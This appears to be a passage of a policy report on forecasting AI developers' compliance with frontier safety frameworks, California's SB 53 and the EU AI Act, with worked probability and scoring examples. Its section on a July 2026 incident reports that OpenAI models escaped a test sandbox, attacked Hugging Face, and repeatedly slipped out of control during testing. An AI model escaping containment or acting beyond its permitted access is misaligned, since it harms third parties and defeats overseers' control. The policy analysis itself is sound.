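|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Anyone |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | Anyone, though people may disagree about what is substantial |
| Follow the published framework | Outsiders, if the promise is specific and its fulfilment is visible |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The company, its staff and sometimes a victim |
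| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of models | Mainly the company and its staff, because the summaries are confidential |

The Danish tax study suggests that compliance should be highest in the first row and least certain in the last two. The state was also slow to prepare for incident reports. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, had not yet released its official reporting system at the time of publication and was offering contact details in the meantime.

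SB 53 costs little to comply with, partly because of how it became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that milder ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before passage. If a law mostly requires what leading companies already do, high compliance is easy to predict but is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

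#### Rules that companies write for themselves

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of model weights. The company decides what the framework says about each subject and must then comply with it. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

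This gives companies unusual influence over Becker's condition. A company can lower C by promising less, and it can lower p by making promises so vague that nobody can prove a breach.

xAI's experience shows the risk of being specific. In August 2025, before the law applied, its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent. The company argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could spot the discrepancy only because xAI had published both a number and a score.

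Gallagher's article comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight and tracks broken promises. Its record of allegations is useful, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the allegations as confirmed violations.

#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project made a claim that could have become the first test case. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, breaking both its own policy and SB 53.

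OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, and it had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report published with the model.

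That defence depends on two claims. The first is that the framework meant what OpenAI says it meant, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The second is that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI could still be right on both points, but its case would be stronger if it had clarified the wording before it had a model to release.

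The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so months without an announcement are only weak evidence that the office had cleared the company.

A similar argument arose over what counts as a new model. On 12 February, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes that Google said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier evaluations still applied, and that it had done additional safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated mode had already been using that model. SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a forecaster who counts missing reports first has to decide which releases qualify.

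#### Separate documents for the law and for voluntary policy

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

The companies have understandable reasons for this. Breaking a promise in the statutory document can lead to a $1 million penalty, while a voluntary policy is easier to revise as the science changes. A company might drop its ambitious goals altogether if they all became legally binding. One document can also serve several governments. OpenAI's statutory framework covers the four areas that the EU's code of practice singles out, even though American state laws don't cover one of them, harmful manipulation on a large scale. The other three are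 cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A company may put its stronger promises in a document that nobody can enforce. Gallagher describes Anthropic's statutory framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework because it is so easy to follow. Anthropic's central promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was in the voluntary policy.

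A second document can also create duties that a company fails to carry out. In its framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four areas. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between June and September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

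This allegation is easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can look for a tier in a published report. OpenAI might argue that its existing assessments meet the law's requirements in substance. If a court disagreed and counted three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so the penalty would be like a $3 fine for someone with $730,000. But assigning the tiers would presumably cost OpenAI very little, so the size of the fine can't fully explain the alleged violations.

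A forecast about compliance with "the company's safety framework" has to specify which document it covers, because Anthropic could fully comply with one while weakening the other.

#### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Like an employer that reports a worker's wages to the tax authority, Hugging Face was a third party with its own evidence of what had happened.

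SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Every developer could therefore have complied with the duty while the state's emergency office received no report of one of the year's most serious AI incidents.

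In August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor such models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. It made the request in the last days of the legislative session and did not say whether it would do this monitoring without a legal requirement.

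The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack that same month. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Bonta sued on 16 November.

The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave investigators little beyond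 public material. OpenAI replied that it has cooperated with his office and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

None of these actions is a penalty under SB 53, but they show why L belongs in Becker's condition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they attribute to its chatbot. A forecaster who considered only the $1 million maximum penalty would have missed what is probably the larger threat. But these losses followed a public attack, so they will deter a company much less from breaches it expects to stay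 hidden.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers more companies and a wider range of harms than California's law. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

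Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed the whole code of practice, but this isn't a compliance rate, because a company that hasn't signed can comply with the Act by other means. The signatures also don't show how thoroughly the companies test their models, because signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where these are needed.

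The European Commission has most of the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, ask for safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, losing access to the European market could be worse than the fine.

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026. A lack of fines by that November would therefore be weak evidence of compliance, because even a case opened on the first day would probably still be running. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A forecaster who expects a fine for an AI model within months would need a reason to think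 the case would move faster than that.

### What New York's and Illinois's laws will test

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. It also creates a dedicated oversight office and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has approved a similar law, SB 315, that also requires outside evaluation, a requirement New York and California both considered and dropped.

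The same few companies will have to follow all three laws, so forecasters can't compare companies inside a state with companies outside it. They can compare each company before and after a new duty begins, and duties that only one state imposes with those that all three share. Several predictions follow from the evidence so far:

- **Statutory frameworks stay thin.** If companies want to limit what others can enforce, they should add few specific promises to their statutory documents, and may remove some before outside evaluators arrive in Illinois. If the second document is only for administrative convenience, the voluntary and statutory texts should move closer together over time.
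- **Shorter deadlines change little by themselves.** When only the company knows about an incident, a 72-hour limit doesn't make detection more likely. More reports after January 2027 would suggest that the new office, the larger fine or a different definition of an incident had an effect. California's emergency office has to start publishing anonymous summaries of incident reports in 2027, which will provide a partial baseline.
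- **Outside evaluation works better if evaluators can see the tests.** Compulsory certification had no discernible effect on chemical companies' emissions. Illinois's rule could do better if evaluators examine models and internal records, and if some of them report failures. Should every evaluation be favourable, the developers may be very careful, or the evaluators may be checking only easy promises.
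- **Evaluators may be scarce.** Late evaluations and rising fees at several developers would point to a shortage. Delays at only one would suggest a problem at that company.

How officials carry out the laws will also affect compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats basic questions about California's law as still open, including which companies it should cover and how detailed a framework must be. Stricter answers would raise C for every developer and lower measured compliance even if no company became less careful.

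The state laws might not last. CSIS describes a federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House proposal for Congress to override them. If a company thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a law will be void before a case ends, its expected fine falls by 40 percent. Companies might then delay expensive preparations, such as hiring evaluators for Illinois, while still publishing frameworks they have already written.

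## Making and scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster is asked in late November 2026 how many of the twenty Seoul signatories will have a published frontier safety framework on 31 December 2027, thirteen months later. The starting count is twelve, but it needs checking. METR's comparison page still gave twelve in June 2026, but it also listed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company had replaced in February, so the page was probably out of date. The Future of Life Institute's evidence from June covers only two of the eight remaining signatories, Mistral and Z.ai. The forecaster should therefore check all twenty companies' websites on the first day and save copies of any frameworks they have published. The example below assumes that this check confirms the count of twelve.

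### The resolution rule

A resolution rule states in advance how the forecaster will decide what happened. Under the pledge, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, a framework has to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and the steps for staying below them. Applying that wording strictly would cause trouble here, because some existing frameworks have vague thresholds. A strict reader could lower the count without any company having changed its policy. The following rule is looser:

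1. A framework counts if it is public and describes how the company tests its most capable models for at least one severe risk, and which results lead the company to act. The twelve existing frameworks count unless a later rule excludes them.
2. A framework that a company sends only to a regulator does not count. A published summary counts if it meets rule 1 by itself.
3. The denominator stays at the original twenty names.
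4. If a signatory merges with or sells itself to another company, it still counts as long as the new owner's published framework covers its models.
5. A signatory that has closed or stopped developing models does not count, even if its old framework is still online. The forecaster reports the number of such companies separately.
6. A framework stops counting when the company removes it without a replacement or announces that it no longer applies. A weaker new version still counts.
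7. Two people check the websites separately in January 2028, using archived copies to confirm dates. A third person, named in advance, settles disagreements.

The second rule could determine Mistral's result. By signing the EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, Mistral promised to notify the AI Office of its framework. It did not promise to publish the framework in full, so it could keep its promise without changing the count.

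Forecasters need the sixth rule because companies often revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Anthropic counts as an adopter throughout, although one version dropped the policy's central promise to pause. A forecaster who cares about such changes needs a second question about what the frameworks contain.

### A probability for each holdout

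Mistral has the strongest reason to publish. It signed the whole EU code, and it told the news agency AFP that it complies with the AI Act (AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). It has also built a larger model, which it released to the public on 29 October, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the model has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The model would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, at about:

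10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

Alibaba has reported training models on 36 trillion tokens, so Mistral could have passed the threshold, but this is far from certain. Mistral also missed the Seoul deadline and didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire.

The evidence on Z.ai is mixed. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only company leader in the Future of Life Institute's index who had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and the company returned the institute's survey. But according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), the company's founder, Tang Jie, argues that AI security comes from openness, not barriers, so he may see little value in a document that sets limits.

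In September 2026, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes principles for grading risks and guidelines for developing models. It could give the three Chinese holdouts a template for their own frameworks, or lead them to conclude that they don't need one.

| Company | Probability | Reason to expect a framework | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
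| Mistral | 0.6 | EU code and a larger model | May share its framework only with the AI Office |
| Z.ai | 0.5 | Leader's public stance, returned the survey | No Chinese signatory has published |
| IBM | 0.4 | Could extend its summary of governance practices | May consider that summary sufficient |
| Samsung | 0.3 | Could extend its on-device framework | Small models pose less severe risks |
| MiniMax | 0.2 | National guidelines could serve as a template | No Chinese signatory has published |
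| Technology Innovation Institute | 0.2 | G42, also based in Abu Dhabi, has published | A state-funded institute faces less pressure from customers |
| 01.AI | 0.1 | National guidelines could serve as a template | Said in 2025 that it would stop training the largest models |
| Inflection AI | 0.1 | Its pledge still stands | Lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 |

IBM also signed the EU code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That adds little to IBM's probability, because the code requires a framework only for models with systemic risk, and IBM's own models are mostly small.

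The expected number of new frameworks is the sum of the eight probabilities, 2.4, which makes the expected total 14.4. If the companies decide independently, each contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance. These add up to 1.44, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 1.2.

The probabilities are judgements and may be too high, since the earlier hazard model's rate of 3.7 percent per quarter implies only 1.2 new frameworks in thirteen months. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), which is one argument for a higher figure. But the code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the duties for systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so most of the holdouts may be unaffected.

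A forecaster who trusts both estimates equally could average them and expect 1.8 new frameworks. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, report that combined forecasts perform well and are more valuable when the methods' errors are not highly correlated. Here the same person would be basing both estimates on the same short record, so averaging would help less than asking several people to judge the companies separately.

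### A new law could move several companies at once

The standard deviation of 1.2 is too small if one event could persuade several holdouts. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a large market will require every company selling general-purpose models there to publish a full framework by mid-2027. The forecaster then estimates each company's probability with and without the law. For Mistral, these could be 0.9 and 0.5, which average to the original figure:

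0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

With the law, the probabilities are 0.8 for Z.ai, 0.7 for IBM, 0.6 for Samsung, and 0.5 each for MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. Without it, each is 0.4 lower. For 01.AI and Inflection, the probability is 0.25 each with the law and 0.05 without it. The expected total is 16.5 with the law and 13.7 without it, and the weighted average is still 14.4.

The variance now has two parts. The average variance within the two cases is 1.245. The difference between them adds:

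0.25 × 0.75 × (16.5 − 13.7)² = 1.47

The total variance is 2.715, so the standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 1.65. This increases the chance of 17 or more frameworks from 4 to 13 percent and doubles the chance that the count stays at twelve.

The forecast also has to allow for companies abandoning their frameworks or closing. None of the twelve frameworks is known to have disappeared, but the record is short. If each has a 3 percent chance of dropping out of the count by the end of 2027, the expected total falls by 0.36, to about 14.0. The table gives the full forecast, with percentages rounded.

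| Total on 31 December 2027 | Independent decisions | No law | Law passes | Both cases combined | After possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 12 | 4% | 12% | 0% | 9% | 14% |
| 13 | 19% | 33% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| 14 | 32% | 33% | 5% | 26% | 23% |
| 15 | 27% | 17% | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| 16 | 13% | 4% | 29% | 10% | 9% |
| 17 or more | 4% | 1% | 50% | 13% | 11% |

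The forecaster could publish this: "We expect 14.0 frameworks, with an 85 percent chance of 12 to 16. If the law passes, we expect 16.1, and if it doesn't, 13.3." The two conditional figures are useful because readers may disagree about how likely the law is to pass. Someone who gives it a 5 percent chance can keep the company estimates for each case and get an overall forecast of 13.5.

Forecasters can also split a forecast by broader scenarios. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, worked with the Future of Life Institute on four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advances and how far companies and countries cooperate. Experts identified developments that could lead to each scenario, and the exercise combined these with probability forecasts. When the forecast is a count out of twenty companies, a condition based on one well-defined law is easier to judge afterwards than a scenario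 such as "more cooperation".

### How much a pledge predicts

In their 2006 review, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments to measure how much changing people's intentions changes what they do. In each experiment, researchers had strengthened the intentions of one group and compared it with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour rose by only 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had stronger intentions than about 75 percent of the control group, but outdid only about 64 percent of it in behaviour.

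These experiments studied individuals, often in matters of health such as exercise. Companies might act on their intentions more often, since they have staff and budgets to carry out decisions. But a company can sign a pledge for publicity without intending to keep it.

The Seoul record gives a more direct estimate. Of the seventeen signatories that had no framework in August 2024, nine (53 percent) had published one by the end of March 2025. Overall, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one, as had two of the four that joined later. These rates overstate the effect of the pledge if some companies would have published anyway. They also don't measure the frameworks' quality. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project graded none of the signatories above B− (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*).

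The original pledge is weak evidence about the eight holdouts now, because all of them made it and missed the deadline. A new promise would be better evidence if it named a document and a date. Suppose MiniMax, currently at 20 percent, promises a framework by June 2027, and companies that go on to publish are three times as likely to make such a promise as those that don't. The odds that MiniMax will publish then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent.

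Specific plans also help individuals follow through. A second review from 2006, by Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran, combined 94 tests of plans that specified when, where and how to act. These plans raised goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that AI companies' promises are often vague, which makes their decisions difficult to predict. The Future of Life Institute also calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to safety practice, because some leaders' reassuring statements don't match their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying. Meta's promise to publish a specification of how its models should behave is a current test of this. Its framework lists what the specification will contain, but the institute had found no published version by June 2026.

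### How accurate human judges are

Experts have a poor record of predicting political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue.

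Predictions of what organisations will decide have been no better. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) gave experts and novices descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a takeover battle and disputes over pay, and asked them to choose each outcome from a short list. Experts were right 32 percent of the time and novices 29 percent, compared with 28 percent for random guessing. Experience didn't improve accuracy either. These conflicts are harder to predict than whether one company will publish a document, because they involve two or more opposing parties. But a holdout's decision also depends on rivals and regulators.

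Later forecasting tournaments gave better results. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team in a competition run by a US intelligence research agency. The team improved accuracy by training people in probability, having them work in groups and giving more weight to the best forecasters. The top 2 percent, called superforecasters, stayed accurate in later years. Most of the competition's questions resolved within about a year, so thirteen months is close to the range in which these methods have worked.

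Metaculus has a few resolved questions about AI companies' safety decisions. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) asked whether any company would promise by 2025 to share extraordinary profits from AI with the public. The community of 121 forecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and no company made the promise. However, 1 percent was probably the final forecast, when companies had little time left to act.

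*Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) was a harder test. OpenAI created such a committee before 2025, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Only 21 people made forecasts, and the available record includes the outcomes but not the forecasters' probabilities, so we can't tell whether they expected OpenAI to be the exception.

Other questions mention policy but are about forecasters' opinions. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) was about whether other forecasters would become more confident that an international AI safety organisation would form. The community gave a 43 percent chance that confidence would rise, and it didn't. The result doesn't show whether anyone can predict the creation of such an organisation.

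The Forecasting Research Institute has a clearer record on AI's capabilities. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated how fast the technology would advance, but that doesn't mean they would underestimate the adoption of safety measures.

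These examples are far too few to estimate how accurately people forecast AI safety commitments or laws. The wider evidence supports starting from past rates and combining several people's estimates. It also suggests treating an industry insider's confidence with caution.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probabilities for yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

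Suppose that only Mistral and IBM publish. Mistral's score is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and Z.ai's is (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25. The average for all eight companies is:

(0.16 + 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 8 = 0.12

This score should be compared with that of the hazard model, which gives every holdout about a 15 percent chance of publishing. The hazard model would score 0.20, so the company-by-company judgements would have been better. If nobody published, the judgements would again score 0.12, but the hazard model would do much better, at 0.02.

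The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

This is lowest when q equals p, so the forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

The total needs a different score, because predicting 13 when the answer is 14 is a smaller mistake than predicting 19. For each possible total, the ranked probability score takes the forecast chance of that total or fewer and compares it with 1 if the final count was that low, or 0 if it was higher. It then adds up the squared differences. The next table uses the last column of the full forecast and assumes the final count is 13.

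| Total | Forecast chance of this total or fewer | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 17 or more | 1.00 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Score | | | 0.53 |

Lower scores are again better. A forecast that names a single total with certainty is scored by its distance from the right answer, as long as both are between 11 and 17. A forecast of "no change" would therefore score 1 here. If the count stayed at twelve, that forecast would score a perfect 0 and the detailed forecast would score about 1.17.

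One total can't show whether a forecaster is skilled. One law could also decide several of the eight company forecasts, so they are not independent tests. The forecaster should also score the 25 percent chance of the law, and score the conditional forecast only for the case that occurs. A useful track record would need dozens of questions about different measures, companies and countries.

### Forecasts that change adoption

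Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of companies' behaviour can affect what it predicts, because the companies can read it. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a false belief can become true because people act on it, as when customers hear a rumour that their bank will fail and cause the failure by withdrawing their money. A forecast of low adoption could similarly reduce adoption if companies that are holding out learn from it that many others are expected to do the same.

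An experiment in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park shows the danger. Robert Cialdini and colleagues placed marked pieces of petrified wood along paths and varied the signs that visitors passed. When the sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, people stole about 8 percent of the pieces. When it simply asked them not to take any, they stole less than 2 percent. "Most signatories have published a framework" and "eight signatories still have none" are both true, but the second may make holding out seem more normal.

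A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. A legislator who reads that voluntary adoption has stalled may propose a law, and campaigners may pressure the companies given the lowest probabilities. A very high forecast could also do harm if it persuaded a government that no law was needed.

A public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public prediction exists when the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast and stays within known limits. Suppose that a low forecast alarms legislators, so that the final count is:

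21 − 0.5 × published forecast

Publishing a forecast of 12 would lead to a count of 15, and publishing 16 would lead to 13. Only a forecast of 14 would come true, because publishing it would lead to a count of 14. Nobody knows the real equation for AI companies, and a forecast from a little-known group would probably have almost no effect on twenty firms.

The problem is more serious when companies wait for each other, as with the conditional pause. A forecast that no developer will pause could come true if developers trust it, and so could a forecast that all will pause. The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose which one to publish, and may end up influencing whether developers pause.

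Forecasters can reduce these problems by publishing what they expect under different policies, as in the example with the law. If a low forecast leads to a new law, the forecast that assumed the law still applies and can be scored. Forecasters can also give a third party a sealed copy of their probabilities for individual companies and release it after the outcome. That would prevent those probabilities from influencing the holdouts, but would also hide them from anyone who could have used them to raise adoption.
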